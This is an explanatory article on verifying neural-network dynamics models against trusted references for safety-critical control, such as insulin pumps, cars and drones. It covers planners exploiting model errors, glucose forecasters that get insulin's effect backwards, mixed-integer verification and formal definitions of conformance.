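# Checking learned neural-network models of physical systems against reference simulators for safety-critical control

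## What is being compared, and why is low prediction error not enough?

A dynamics model predicts how a physical system changes and how it responds to control. Engineers have long written these models by hand, as equations of motion or physiology. Increasingly, they instead train neural networks on recorded or simulated behaviour, because a network can capture effects that the equations leave out and can fit a particular patient or vehicle. Some controllers for insulin pumps, cars and drones use these networks' predictions to choose their actions. Conformance checking compares such a network with a trusted model of the same system and tries to establish that the two agree, in a precisely defined sense, under all the conditions in which the controller will operate.

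The *state* is the list of numbers that describes the system at one moment, and the *control input* is the list of numbers that the controller can set. *CAPE* (Ali, Arrafi and colleagues, 2026) compared racing controllers on a simulated car. The car's state consists of its forward velocity, sideways velocity and yaw rate (how fast it is turning), and its inputs are throttle and steering angle. A one-step model takes the current state x and input u and returns the state one time step later, f(x, u). Sometimes no sensor measures the whole state, so the network takes recent measurements and inputs instead. *Conformance Verification for Neural Network Models of Glucose-Insulin Dynamics* (Kushner, Sankaranarayanan and Breton, 2020) trained networks to predict blood glucose an hour ahead from the last thirty minutes of glucose readings and insulin doses, seven of each.

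### How a controller uses the predictions

The usual scheme is model predictive control (MPC). The controller starts from the current state, proposes a sequence of inputs, and runs the model forward by feeding each predicted state back in as the next starting point. It scores the predicted trajectory, changes the inputs, and repeats until it has a sequence that scores well. It then applies only the first input, measures the system again, and starts over. The number of steps it looks ahead is the *horizon*.

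Insulin dosing shows why prediction matters. In *Models, Devices, Properties, and Verification of Artificial Pancreas Systems*, Kushner, Bequette and colleagues compare it to cruise control in a car with a sticky accelerator and no brake. Infused insulin reaches its peak effect after about 75 minutes and stays in the body for three to five hours, and the pump cannot remove it. If a controller only responded to each rise in glucose with a proportional dose, the insulin would still be lowering glucose long after the rise had passed.

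But the search selects inputs for their *predicted* outcome. A candidate can score well because it is good or because the model overestimates it, and a more thorough search finds more candidates of both kinds. Boney, Di Palo and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders*, called planning "effectively an adversarial attack against the agent's own forward model". They trained a network on data from a simulated chemical reactor under conventional control, then optimised the three valve settings to raise production from 100 to 130 kmol/h. The resulting plan switched the valves abruptly and violated the reactor's 300 kPa pressure limit, and the simulated reactor's trajectory was far from the network's prediction. Replanning after every step corrects some of this error by using new measurements. It can also make the error worse, because each new search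 starts from the previous solution, which in effect gives the optimiser more iterations to find the model's errors.

In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026), Tian, Wen and Li measured how often this happens. Their planner samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, samples again around those, and repeats. They executed its current plan in the simulator after every round. On a task of steering through a door between two rooms, 56% of plans succeeded after 11 rounds, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the predicted cost kept falling. Restricting actions to the range in the training data helped only partly, because unfamiliar combinations of familiar actions could still make a plan fail. On a robot-arm task, where just 3% of the planned actions left that range, the restriction did not change the share of solved problems that the planner failed in later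 rounds.

The effect is not universal. In Tian and colleagues' tests, six of the thirteen combinations of model, task and planner lost at most 8% of the problems they had solved. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) had earlier reported almost no gap between predicted and simulated cost for the same kind of sampling search, and a growing gap for gradient descent. Agrawal and colleagues measured this on a maze task, and Tian and colleagues also saw no losses on that maze with the same family of learned model, so the two results need not conflict. The task seems to matter at least as much as the search method.

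A lower average error also doesn't reliably improve control. In *Structured Residual Dynamics Augmented Predictive Control for Indirect Drone-Ball Manipulation*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a real drone to tilt a beam and roll a ball to a chosen spot. They compared three predictors: plain equations, the equations with a correction built from slope and friction terms, and the equations with a small neural network as the correction. On recordings kept out of training, the neural version was the most accurate. Its position error one second ahead was 36% lower than that of the plain equations, compared with 20% lower for the slope-and-friction version. In flight, however, the neural version performed worst, with a steady error of 19.4 cm in holding the ball still, against 3.6 cm for the plain equations and 1.8 cm for the slope-and-friction version.

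One plausible reason is that recordings test the model under commands that some controller has already given, whereas MPC needs predictions of what *other* commands would do. Half a second ahead, the neural version predicted that a small change in commanded velocity would move the ball slightly in the direction opposite to the other two models' predictions. The numerical solver also converged on only 81 of 156 saved control problems with the neural version, compared with 153 with the slope-and-friction correction. Liu and colleagues do not claim to have settled the cause, but *History, Adaptation, and Hidden Gain* (2026) is consistent with this explanation. In a simulated population of neurons, better one-step prediction again failed to give better control, and the mismatch disappeared once the network received an estimate of how strongly inputs were acting.

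### The system, the reference and the network

The *physical system* is the actual car or patient, and nobody has its exact equations. The *reference model*, M, is the trusted description of that system, which may be a set of equations, a simulator, or a simpler model that encodes known science. The *learned model*, f, is the neural network. The controller uses f to optimise its control inputs, but applies them to the physical system, which control engineers call the plant. *Discounted MPC and infinite-horizon optimal control under plant-model mismatch* (2026) starts from this arrangement.

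Often there is a fourth object, the source of the training data, and it need not be M. Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues (2022), in *Guaranteed Conformance of Neurosymbolic Models to Natural Constraints*, trained networks on data from detailed simulators and then held them to much simpler references:

| System | Source of training data | Reference M | What M contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | CARLA, a driving simulator with varied terrain | Unicycle equations | A car at rest with no input stays at rest |
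| Person with type 1 diabetes | UVA/Padova patient simulator | A linear time-series model with negative weights on insulin | More insulin lowers predicted glucose |
| Drone | PyBullet, with drag, downwash and ground effect | Standard quadrotor equations | Balanced thrust keeps the drone hovering |

M is useful because it gets certain basic facts right everywhere, even though it is not the most faithful model available in any of these rows. Networks with good accuracy on their data have failed to do this for both the resting car and insulin. *Learning and Verifying Conformant Data-Driven Models for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sankaranarayanan, Heckman and colleagues) therefore treats accuracy and conformance as separate checks on a learned model.

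Sridhar and colleagues look for the network that best fits the data while staying within a fixed distance ε (the *tolerance*) of M. Choosing ε takes judgement. If ε is zero, the network can only copy M and learns nothing from the detailed simulator about downwash or terrain, but a large ε lets it break the rules that M was chosen for.

In *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics*, by contrast, Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues (2025) start from known equations and train a network as a stand-in that is easier to analyse. Here M is the better model, and any difference between the network and M is an error in the network.

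### Measuring the gap

A car small enough to work out by hand makes the definitions concrete. Its speed v lies between 0 and 30 m/s, the controller commands an acceleration a, and one step lasts a tenth of a second. The reference is

M(v, a) = v + 0.1(a − 0.01v²).

The term 0.01v² is air drag, far stronger here than on any real car so that its curve shows up in the numbers. Suppose that training has produced the network

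f(v, a) = v + 0.1a − 0.015v − 0.03·max(0, v − 15).

The function max(0, z) is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, a standard component of neural networks. It makes f piecewise linear, with two straight segments that replace the drag curve and match it at 0, 15 and 30 m/s. Both models pass the resting-car check, since each returns 0 for v = 0 and a = 0.

Subtracting M from f cancels the commanded acceleration and leaves the one-step gap. This gap, f − M, is 0.001·v(v − 15) up to 15 m/s and 0.001·(v − 15)(v − 30) from there to 30 m/s. Each expression is zero at the ends of its interval and largest in magnitude at the midpoint, so the worst gap is 0.05625 m/s, at v = 7.5 and v = 22.5 m/s. At both speeds f predicts too much drag.

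That looks harmless until a controller acts on it. Holding 7.5 m/s requires an acceleration command of 0.5625 m/s² under M and exactly double that under f. If the real car behaved like M, a controller relying on f would speed it up while predicting a constant speed.

Averaging the gaps gives a smaller figure than the worst gap. If all speeds are equally common, the *mean error*, which is the average size of the gap over a set of samples, is 0.0375 m/s. The *root-mean-square error* (RMSE), which is the square root of the average squared gap, is about 0.041 m/s. Both depend on which samples are included. If the test drives all took place between 13 and 17 m/s, the RMSE would be about 0.016 m/s, less than a third of the worst gap, with no change to either model. This problem is more serious for glucose data. In the patient records that Kushner and colleagues used, only 6% of readings fell in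 the dangerously low range, so an average barely reflects accuracy in that range.

The *worst-case error* over a region is the largest gap between the model's and the simulator's outputs at any state and input in it, including points nobody sampled. When the output has several components, a common measure of the gap is the *maximum norm*, the largest absolute difference in any single component. Components in different units need to be scaled first or given separate tolerances. *Pointwise closeness* with tolerance ε means the worst-case error in the maximum norm is at most ε. It is one of several formal meanings of conformance, and it is the property Mathiesen and colleagues set out to prove.

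A worst-case tolerance also places some limit on the kind of fault that may have spoiled the drone's control. If f and M differ by at most ε at each of two inputs, the changes they predict between those inputs differ by at most 2ε. If M predicts a change larger than 2ε, f must therefore predict a change in the same direction. When M predicts a smaller change, as it does for most of the adjustments a fast controller makes, the tolerance doesn't guarantee that f will predict the same direction.

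The *Lipschitz constant*, L, bounds how much a function's output can change per unit change in its input. In the car example, raising v by 1 m/s changes the output of M by at most 1 m/s and that of f by at most 0.985 m/s. L therefore limits how much a function can vary between two points where its value is known. *Verifiable Error Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural KKL Observers* (2026) certifies both a worst-case error and a Lipschitz bound over a region for networks that estimate a system's hidden state.

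### Testing and proving

Each test checks only one input. Someone who tested the car network at 0, 15 and 30 m/s, the two ends and the middle of its range, would measure zero error at all three speeds. A finer grid would do much better, but the measurements alone would not show the error between grid points. Training has the same limit. Mathiesen and colleagues reduce the worst-case error by adding the largest error in each batch to the training loss, but this covers only the sampled points, and they verify the network separately afterwards.

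A proof covers every point of the region, typically through an exhaustive search for a *counterexample*, a concrete input at which the claim fails. For example, the speed 7.5 m/s is a counterexample to the claim that f stays within 0.05 m/s of M. If the tolerance is 0.06 m/s, the two formulas for the gap show that there is no counterexample at any speed from 0 to 30 m/s and any acceleration.

Networks of practical size need software for this. Verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, as Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) recall in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, so tools that always reach a definite answer can take exponentially long. Faster tools compute a *sound bound*, a number that is never smaller than the true worst case but may be larger. In the car example, drag removes between 0 and 0.9 m/s per step over the whole range in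 both M and f. A method that used only those two facts, ignoring that both amounts depend on the same v, would conclude that the gap is at most 0.9 m/s. This bound is sound, but it is sixteen times the real worst gap and can't show that the network meets a tolerance of 0.06. When a sound bound exceeds the tolerance, the outcome is "unknown" because the network may well be within the tolerance, and the tool has to split the region into smaller pieces or use a more precise bounding method.

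Even an exact proof holds only within the region it covers. In the car example, the gap at 40 m/s is 0.25 m/s, more than four times the largest gap below 30 m/s. The gap has also changed sign, so f now predicts too little drag.

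## How do accurate learned models go wrong?

Kushner and colleagues published the founding study of this problem in 2020. They trained three networks to forecast blood glucose and exhaustively searched each one for a single mistake, forecasting higher glucose when the insulin dose increases. Two of the networks made this mistake, and their accuracy figures did not distinguish them from the third.

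### Why glucose records mislead

In type 1 diabetes, the immune system destroys the pancreatic cells that make insulin, the hormone that lets the body's cells take up glucose from the blood. People with the disease therefore have to take insulin. Too little insulin leaves glucose high, which damages organs over the years, and too much can push glucose low enough to cause coma or death. An artificial pancreas automates the dosing. A sensor measures glucose every five minutes, an algorithm forecasts glucose and chooses a dose, and a pump delivers it.

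The insulin pump can only lower glucose. The hormone glucagon raises it, but when Kushner and colleagues wrote, no commercial device could dose glucagon because nobody sold a shelf-stable form suited to variable doses. If the pump delivers too much insulin, the wearer has to correct it by eating or drinking something sugary. This makes it especially dangerous for a forecasting model to predict that insulin raises glucose, because a controller that relies on the model can respond to low glucose by giving more insulin.

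Pumps deliver insulin in two ways. Basal insulin is a trickle of less than 0.1 units (U) at a time, which offsets the glucose the liver releases between meals. A bolus is a single larger dose. People take a meal bolus, typically more than 1 U, before eating, and a correction bolus, usually smaller, when their glucose is high.

The mistake probably comes from meal boluses, the large insulin doses people take just before eating. The food raises glucose, and the fall due to the insulin becomes visible only 60 to 120 minutes later. The pump logs the insulin precisely, but meal records are often unreliable or missing, so designers tend to leave meals out of the network's inputs. In the remaining data, large doses come just before rises in glucose, and a network trained on such data can learn to predict that insulin raises glucose.

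Better meal records would not necessarily fix this. *The importance of interpreting machine learning models for blood glucose prediction* points out that people choose a meal bolus almost in proportion to the carbohydrate they are about to eat. The two inputs therefore rise and fall together, and a network can fit their combined effect without learning the effect of each.

Glucose usually falls after a correction bolus, which is given without a meal, so these boluses have the right pattern. The mix of boluses in the training data therefore partly determines what a network learns.

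### Three networks with almost the same error

All three networks forecast glucose 60 minutes ahead from the last half hour's seven glucose readings and seven insulin doses. M1 is a plain network with two layers of eight ReLU neurons. In M2, some first-layer neurons receive only glucose readings and the others only insulin doses, and the second layer combines the two groups. This design comes from *Robust Data-Driven Control of Artificial Pancreas Systems using Neural Networks*, by Dutta, Kushner and Sankaranarayanan. It imitates physiological models, which first add up recent doses into "insulin on board", the insulin still active in the body. M3 has the same layout as M2 but restricts the signs of some weights.

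The data came from the observation period of a clinical trial, during which people aged 11 to 57 wore a sensor and a pump at home for 38 days on average. The paper gives the number of people as 24 in one place and 29 in another. Kushner and colleagues dropped every sequence in which a meal fell between the last input and the time of the forecast, because no network could have predicted the meal. They used 80% of the remaining sequences for training and 20% for testing, with at least three hours between training and test data, because glucose readings close together in time are nearly the same.

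Dropping those sequences should have weakened the meal effect, but it would not have removed meals that nobody logged or meals eaten during the half hour of inputs.

| Model | Structure | RMSE (mg/dL) | Forecasts within 20% of the true value | Can more insulin raise the forecast? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | Plain | 46 | 63% | Yes |
| M2 | Glucose and insulin separate in the first layer | 47 | 62% | Yes |
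| M3 | As M2, with sign constraints | 46 | 61% | No |
| Naive forecast | Repeats the current reading | 56 | 58% | No |

These accuracy figures gave no reason to prefer M3 over the other networks, and M3 had the smallest share of forecasts within 20%.

### Turning the law into a search

Kushner and colleagues wanted to check that, all else being equal, more insulin does not raise predicted glucose. The textbook condition is that the derivative of the forecast with respect to each dose is never positive. But a ReLU network has no derivative at its kinks, so they defined the property with small finite steps.

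Let F be the function that the network computes, D the region of inputs to check, and x_j one particular input, such as the insulin dose 15 minutes ago. F is *δ-monotonically decreasing* in x_j if

F(x₁, …, x_j + s, …, x_n) ≤ F(x₁, …, x_j, …, x_n)

for every point of D and every increase s between 0 and δ that stays inside D. Kushner and colleagues set δ to 0.1 U. Small steps are enough as long as the allowed doses form an unbroken range. An increase of 1 U is ten steps of 0.1 U, and if none of the ten raises the forecast, the whole increase doesn't either. Despite the name, a forecast that doesn't change at all also satisfies the definition.

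Running the network once gives the forecast for one dose, but checking the law requires comparing forecasts for two. Kushner and colleagues so built a larger network from two identical copies of the original. Both copies receive the same seven glucose readings and the same values for six of the seven insulin doses. The remaining dose, the one under test, is x_j in the first copy and x_j + ε in the second, where ε is anything from 0 to 0.1 U. The larger network subtracts the first forecast from the second to give z. Any input that makes z positive is a counterexample. Since z is always 0 when ε is 0, the original network passes if the largest value of z over the region is 0. The check must be repeated for each of the seven insulin doses.

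The two copies must share their inputs, just as f and M had to share the speed v in the car example, because bounding the two forecasts separately would give a bound on z too loose to be useful.

The region D came from a few simple limits:

- Every glucose reading lies between 40 and 400 mg/dL, the range of the sensor.
- Consecutive readings differ by at most 25 mg/dL.
- The dose under test lies between 0 and 5 U.
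- The other six doses lie between 0 and 0.1 U, because two large boluses within half an hour would be unusual.

What remains is to find the largest z. Kushner and colleagues did this with a mixed-integer linear program, which maximises a linear expression subject to linear inequalities, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. Everything in the network is already linear except the ReLU units, and Dutta and colleagues give the standard way to write those as inequalities. Take a unit with input a and output y = max(0, a). Add a switch q that can only be 0 or 1, and a constant B that is larger than any value the unit can reach. The unit then becomes four constraints:

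- y ≥ a
- y ≤ a + Bq
- y ≥ 0
- y ≤ B(1 − q)

With q = 0, the first two constraints force y to equal a, and the third requires a to be at least 0, so the unit is on. With q = 1, the last two force y to be 0, and the first requires a to be at most 0, so the unit is off. If a is −2, for example, q = 0 would require y to be both −2 and at least 0, which is impossible, so the solver has to set q to 1 and y to 0, the ReLU's output. The encoding is exact. The choice of B affects solving speed, and interval arithmetic on the network can provide a tight value.

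M1 has 16 ReLU units, so its two copies need 32 switches, which have about 4.3 billion possible settings. A solver can rule out large groups of these settings without trying each one. It lets some switches take any value between 0 and 1, which gives an upper limit on z for a whole group, and discards the group if that limit is no higher than the largest z found so far.

Running time grows unevenly with network size. Dutta, Kushner and colleagues report that *Sherlock*, a tool that alternates solver queries with fast local search, took under two seconds on one processor core to bound the output of a network with 425 neurons. It took almost six hours for one with 3,822 neurons, but only three and a half minutes for one with 6,845. Glucose networks like M1 are much smaller than these.

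### What the search found

M1 and M2 both violated the law. The worst case was M2's response to the dose given 15 minutes before the current time. Extra insulin in that dose could raise the forecast at a rate of about 250 mg/dL per unit, while the normal glucose range, 70 to 180 mg/dL, is only 110 mg/dL wide.

One of the first counterexamples for M2 had a glucose history of 176, 151, 176, 151, 127, 102 and 77 mg/dL. Increasing the dose at 15 minutes from 0.09 to 0.2 U raised the forecast from 287 to 313 mg/dL. Kushner and colleagues objected to this example because real glucose seldom zigzags like that. Simple limits on each reading and each step allow many histories that no patient is likely to have, and a network could fail only on those.

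So they ran the check again with real histories. They took 10,800 sequences of seven glucose readings from the trial data and solved a separate program for each one, with the glucose values fixed and only the insulin free to vary. The worst violations were nearly as large as before. This is one of them, again for M2:

| Minutes before now | 30 | 25 | 20 | 15 | 10 | 5 | 0 | Forecast for 60 minutes ahead |
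|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose (mg/dL) | 81 | 79 | 77 | 76 | 75 | 72 | 43 | |
| Insulin (U), original | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 181.4 |
| Insulin (U), increased | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 207.7 |

This person's glucose is dangerously low, at 43 mg/dL, and falling. M2 predicts that it will be slightly above normal in an hour, and that another 0.1 U of insulin 15 minutes ago would have made it 26.3 mg/dL higher than that. A controller can't change a past dose, but a dose given now will occupy the same place in the network's inputs 15 minutes from now, so a controller that plans ahead with M2 would run into the same error.

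The last drop in this history, from 72 to 43 mg/dL, exceeds the first check's limit of 25 mg/dL per step. It may be a sensor fault, but a controller would still receive the reading. The region that was supposed to cover every plausible input thus excluded a real recording but included the zigzag history.

The evidence from Kushner and colleagues is a little weaker than their conclusion that the violations "were not edge cases". They took the maximum over all 10,800 histories, which shows that large violations occur on some real histories but not how many. The solver also chose the insulin doses, rather than using the ones those people had received.

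They also repeated the search within separate glucose ranges, with the allowed change per step reduced to 15 mg/dL. The violations in M1 and M2 were much smaller when glucose was between 180 and 300 mg/dL, and larger in the normal and low ranges. This fits the bolus explanation, because people take correction boluses when glucose is high, and 48% of the readings were above 180 mg/dL. A model that reverses the effect of insulin mainly at normal and low glucose is wrong where an overdose does the most harm. Varying the largest allowed bolus from 1 to 10 U did not change the results, because the worst cases involved small doses.

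A predictive controller's search for a good plan can lead it to such errors, as the earlier planning examples showed. Dutta and colleagues had built a controller that uses the same mixed-integer encoding to find the insulin dose with the best forecast from a glucose network. In simulation, it kept glucose in range about 73% of the time, but in some runs the "patient" was a second neural network trained on the same data, which could share the first network's mistakes about insulin. Their clinical data was less exposed to the meal effect, however, because it covered only nights and they discarded the first three hours of each.

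### Why the sign-constrained network passes

M3 passed both checks, as the signs of its weights guarantee. Every weight from an insulin input to the first layer is zero or negative, and the weights that carry the result through the second layer to the output are zero or positive. If one dose goes up, the input to each insulin neuron therefore falls or stays the same. A ReLU never turns a decrease into an increase, so the neuron's output also falls or stays the same. The later weights preserve that direction, so the forecast cannot rise.

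Kushner and colleagues trained M3 with ordinary gradient descent, setting any weight with the wrong sign to zero along the way. The general rule is that the product of the weights along every path from the insulin input to the output must not be positive. The argument needs no solver, works for networks far too large to search, and holds for every possible input, including histories outside the region D. M3 was only slightly less accurate than M1, with the same RMSE and two percentage points fewer forecasts within 20% of the true value.

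The guarantee covers only the direction of insulin's effect, so even the naive forecast, which ignores insulin, satisfies the same law. In M3, insulin affects the forecast only through ReLU neurons with a negative weight on a dose, and each of these switches off once that dose is large enough. Beyond some dose, which depends on the trained weights, M3's forecast therefore stops falling, although a real patient's glucose would fall further. A controller using M3 would predict no added risk of low glucose from increasing the dose beyond that point.

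A fuller specification can rule this out. *Towards Developing Safety Assurance Cases for Learning-Enabled Medical Cyber-Physical Systems* (Bagheri, Lamp and colleagues, 2023) lists requirements for a learned glucose predictor. One is that insulin has an inverse effect on glucose. Another, which a flat forecast would fail, is that glucose must change by at least a set amount within a set time after a bolus. Others cover the delay before insulin acts and the effects of meals and exercise.

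### A car that moves by itself

Some months before the glucose study, Narasimhamurthy, Kushner and colleagues (2019) reported an equally basic failure in *Verifying Conformance of Neural Network Models*. A network trained on recordings of a real car failed the resting-car check by predicting that the car would move from a standstill with zero throttle.

Sridhar and colleagues later saw the same thing in networks they had trained themselves. They started each simulated car at rest, set all control inputs to zero, and fed the network's predictions back into it for 20 steps. The cars drifted from the starting point. This happened even with networks trained by the augmented Lagrangian method, which adds a penalty for breaking a constraint and adjusts the penalty's weight during training. Only their own design, which restricts the network's output directly, kept the car in place.

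One run of the network at zero speed and zero throttle is enough to find this failure, without a solver. Average error is still unlikely to reveal it, because driving recordings mostly show a moving car. Ordinary training does not force the output to be exactly zero at that point.

Other laws for vehicles do need a search. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues give two examples. Braking must never increase speed, and on a flat road speed must never increase without throttle. Both must hold at every speed and steering angle. Checking the second law takes only one copy of the network, because the current speed is already an input. A solver can set the throttle to zero and maximise the predicted speed minus the current speed, and any positive result is a counterexample.

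The two errors seem to have different causes. Recordings of a vehicle at rest would probably help with the car, but more glucose data of the same kind would not help, because every new meal bolus repeats the misleading pattern.

### Do newer glucose models respond correctly to insulin?

M1 and M2 were very small, and an error of 46 mg/dL is large by current standards. *From Prediction to Practice* (Namazi and Shakeri, 2026) tested five kinds of neural forecaster on data from four clinical trials and reported 60-minute RMSEs of 22 to 33 mg/dL, although the figures are hard to compare exactly because the patients differed. Two studies from 2026 tested whether more accurate networks also get the effect of insulin right, and found that they mostly do not.

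*PMB-NN* (Zhang, Que and Wang, 2026) compared several standard architectures on six to eight weeks of records from each of 25 people with automated insulin pumps. Recurrent networks, including long short-term memory networks (LSTMs) and gated recurrent units (GRUs), process the history step by step and carry a summary forward. Transformers weigh all parts of the history against each other, and temporal convolutional networks slide filters along it. The paper also tested a four-parameter physiological equation and its own hybrid, a convolutional network penalized during training for disagreeing with that equation.

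They then took moments from the test data when glucose was at least 180 mg/dL, added a correction bolus of up to 2 U to the inputs, and counted how often the forecast fell or stayed the same. The errors below are for forecasts 60 minutes ahead in periods with complete insulin records. The last column gives medians over participants, recording periods and forecast times for the largest dose.

| Model | Median absolute error (mg/dL) | Forecasts that fell or stayed level after a bolus |
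|---|---|---|
| GRU | 23.00 | 11% |
| Convolutional network | 23.66 | 71% |
| Transformer | 24.27 | 41% |
| LSTM | 24.41 | 1% |
| Hybrid | 25.00 | 85% |
| Physiological equation | 28.01 | 100% |

The GRU had the lowest error but usually got the direction wrong, and the LSTM got it wrong almost every time. The physiological equation always got the direction right, because its formula fixes the sign, but it had the highest error. The hybrid differed greatly from the other networks in how often it got the direction right, even though the differences in error were small and not statistically significant in these periods.

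These tests took place at high glucose, where Kushner and colleagues had found the mildest violations, so the mix of boluses cannot be the whole explanation. The pumps may also contribute, because an automated pump gives more insulin when glucose is already rising, and glucose often keeps rising for a while afterward. Carbohydrate doesn't have this problem, since glucose rises after people eat it. Zhang and colleagues found that every model responded in the right direction to added carbohydrate at low glucose in nearly all tested records.

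The test of direction is lenient because it counts an unchanged forecast as correct. The hybrid's responses were also small, with 2 U of extra insulin lowering its median 60-minute forecast by just 3.9 mg/dL. When the inputs had a higher running total of active insulin instead of an added bolus, the hybrid's forecast went in the right direction only 57% of the time.

Recordings of real patients don't show what glucose would have done under a different insulin dose, so Namazi and Shakeri used the UVA/Padova patient simulator. They trained forecasters on simulated patients under a version of Control-IQ, a commercial dosing algorithm. For 20 patients kept out of training, they simulated each episode several times with the same history and meals but different insulin. The forecasters received the planned insulin as an input, so Namazi and Shakeri could compare the predicted effects with the simulated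 ones four hours later.

When the basal rate changed, the five neural forecasters that respond to insulin predicted the right direction in only 5.5% to 9.5% of cases, so they had learned the effect of basal insulin almost entirely backwards. Predictions were better for extra boluses, with the GRU right in 76% of cases and two transformer-based models in 48% and 62%. The problem isn't specific to neural networks, since ARIMAX, a classical linear time-series model, did best on boluses (86%) but worst on basal insulin (4.7%).

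Namazi and Shakeri's data suggest that the forecasters failed because the records were misleading about insulin's effect. In the ordinary simulated records, an extra unit of basal insulin was associated with glucose that was 65.5 mg/dL *higher*, because the algorithm raises the basal rate when glucose is high or rising. When they changed the basal rate themselves, an extra unit lowered glucose by 11.5 mg/dL. For boluses, the two figures were 7.5 mg/dL higher and 3.3 mg/dL lower, a much smaller contradiction in absolute terms. The forecasters failed most badly on basal insulin, where the records were most misleading, though Namazi and Shakeri caution that these associations do not prove a single cause.

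The GRU results of 76% here and 11% in Zhang and colleagues' test do not directly conflict. One GRU learned from simulated patients and forecast the state four hours after a bolus, when most of the insulin had acted. The other learned from real records and forecast at most two hours ahead.

A model that got the direction right could still choose doses poorly. Namazi and Shakeri used each model to pick the best of 14 bolus options, scored by the predicted risk from high and low glucose. The best model matched the simulator's choice in 31% of episodes. ARIMAX, which scored 86% on direction, matched it in 6%. For basal insulin, the best model matched the simulator in 11% of episodes, the same rate as picking one of the nine options at random. The comparison was unfair to the models because only the simulator had information about future meals. The scoring also stopped after four hours, so it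 may have favoured large doses whose risks come later. But the models still chose poorly when Namazi and Shakeri excluded the largest increases.

A network can also fail by nearly ignoring insulin. *The Driver-Blindness Phenomenon* (2025) argues that deep sequence models tend to forecast glucose from past glucose alone, because recent readings predict the next ones well. It describes an earlier experiment in which an LSTM forecast glucose much more accurately than the rule-based system Loop. When the LSTM controlled the insulin, however, it kept glucose in range for markedly less of the time than Loop did. One linear forecaster in Namazi and Shakeri's test handled each input separately, so its glucose forecast could not respond to insulin. Like the naive forecast, it would still pass a check for δ-monotonicity.

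These studies count failures at sampled inputs, which gives an idea of how common the mistake is. The 2020 study by Kushner and colleagues did not provide this, since it searched for the worst case. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues had called glucose models learned from clinical trials "dangerously flawed". Models with several standard architectures are now known to be wrong more often than not, at least for some kinds of dose.

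Some newer designs train the model to respond in the expected direction. *Interventional Flow Matching* (Dolatpour Fathkouhi, Lee and Shakeri, 2026) penalises a model whenever its local response to insulin or carbohydrate has the wrong sign or an implausible size. A penalty makes violations rarer but doesn't rule them out. Zhang and colleagues' hybrid was also trained with a penalty, and its forecasts still rose after about 15% of the added boluses.

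## What exactly does it mean for a model to conform?

Kushner and colleagues used "conformance" to mean obeying a law about insulin, while Sridhar and colleagues used it to mean staying within ε of a reference model. Engineers who compare simulators with real machines use the word in several other senses. The definition determines which conclusions an engineer can carry from one model to another.

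### Closeness and laws

Pointwise closeness requires that, for a region D of states and inputs,

‖f(x, u) − M(x, u)‖∞ ≤ ε for every (x, u) in D.

The bars with the ∞ stand for the maximum norm. Because the condition is symmetric, a limit proved for either M or f also holds for the other once it is loosened by ε. For example, if M never predicts glucose below 80 mg/dL in D and ε is 5 mg/dL, then f never predicts glucose below 75 mg/dL in D.

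Property conformance requires f to obey a stated law everywhere in D. Kushner and colleagues, for example, checked δ-monotonicity. An engineer may take the law from M, but the check doesn't use M.

If M obeys the insulin law, closeness passes the law on to f only approximately. Take two inputs that are identical except for one insulin dose, which is d in the first and a larger dose d′ in the second. Closeness gives

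f(d′) ≤ M(d′) + ε and f(d) ≥ M(d) − ε.

Subtracting the second inequality from the first gives

f(d′) − f(d) ≤ 2ε − [M(d) − M(d′)].

The bracket is the amount by which M's forecast falls from d to d′, which is never negative because M obeys the law. So f can still rise by up to 2ε minus M's fall, and it rises by that much if it is ε below M at d and ε above M at d′. Closeness to M rules out a rise in f only where M falls by at least 2ε.

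Suppose that M falls by 30 mg/dL per unit of insulin and that ε is 5 mg/dL. For an extra 0.1 U, M falls by 3 mg/dL, but f may rise by 7 mg/dL. The tolerance rules out a rise only if the increase is at least a third of a unit. A pump's basal insulin comes in steps of less than 0.1 U, so a controller adjusting it would have no guarantee about whether f rises or falls. The tolerance also doesn't limit the slope of f, because smaller steps allow steeper rises. An extra 0.01 U allows a rise of 9.7 mg/dL, or 970 mg/dL per unit.

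By the same inequality, if a network's forecast rises by r when the dose increases, every reference that satisfies the law must differ from the network by at least r/2 at one of the two inputs. In the 2020 study, network M2's forecast rose by 26.3 mg/dL when the dose increased by 0.1 U, so no reference that satisfies the law can be within 13 mg/dL of it at both inputs. Even a tolerance of 15 mg/dL, less than a third of M2's root-mean-square error, could let this mistake through.

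Obeying a law does not ensure that a model's forecasts are close to the reference simulator's. If M matched the simulator exactly, adding 100 mg/dL to every forecast would produce a model that obeys the insulin law as well as M does but is always off by 100 mg/dL.

One could try to make up for this by adding more laws to the list. Wang, Bonakdarpour and colleagues (2020) define two systems as conforming if they satisfy the same set of specifications of interest. They study a probabilistic version, with specifications written in Signal Temporal Logic, a formal language for statements such as "glucose is back above 70 mg/dL within 30 minutes". This definition lets an engineer draw conclusions about the listed specifications and no others.

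Abbas, Hoxha and colleagues (2014), in *Conformance Testing as Falsification for Cyber-Physical Systems*, argue that a list of requirements is not enough, because some requirements exist only in plain-language test plans and some components are too opaque to verify. For any learned model, I think their best argument is that such a list leaves out behaviour nobody thought to specify.

For example, the sign-constrained glucose network M3 satisfies the insulin law, but its forecast stops responding to insulin above some dose. Comparing its outputs with those of a good reference would reveal this flaw without anyone having to specify the requirement first.

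### Tolerance in time as well as value

Controllers act on whole predicted sequences, so a conformance check must compare whole traces. The simplest criterion is that two traces differ by at most ε at every moment. This works badly when outputs change suddenly. If a gear change drops the engine speed by 1,000 rpm and the model predicts the drop 50 milliseconds late, the traces differ by 1,000 rpm for those 50 milliseconds, although most engineers would call the prediction good.

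Abbas and colleagues therefore allow a tolerance τ in time as well as a tolerance ε in value. Two sampled traces y and y′ are (τ, ε)-close if

- for every sample of y, taken at time t, there is a sample of y′ at some time s with |t − s| < τ and |y(t) − y′(s)| < ε, and
- the same holds with y and y′ exchanged.

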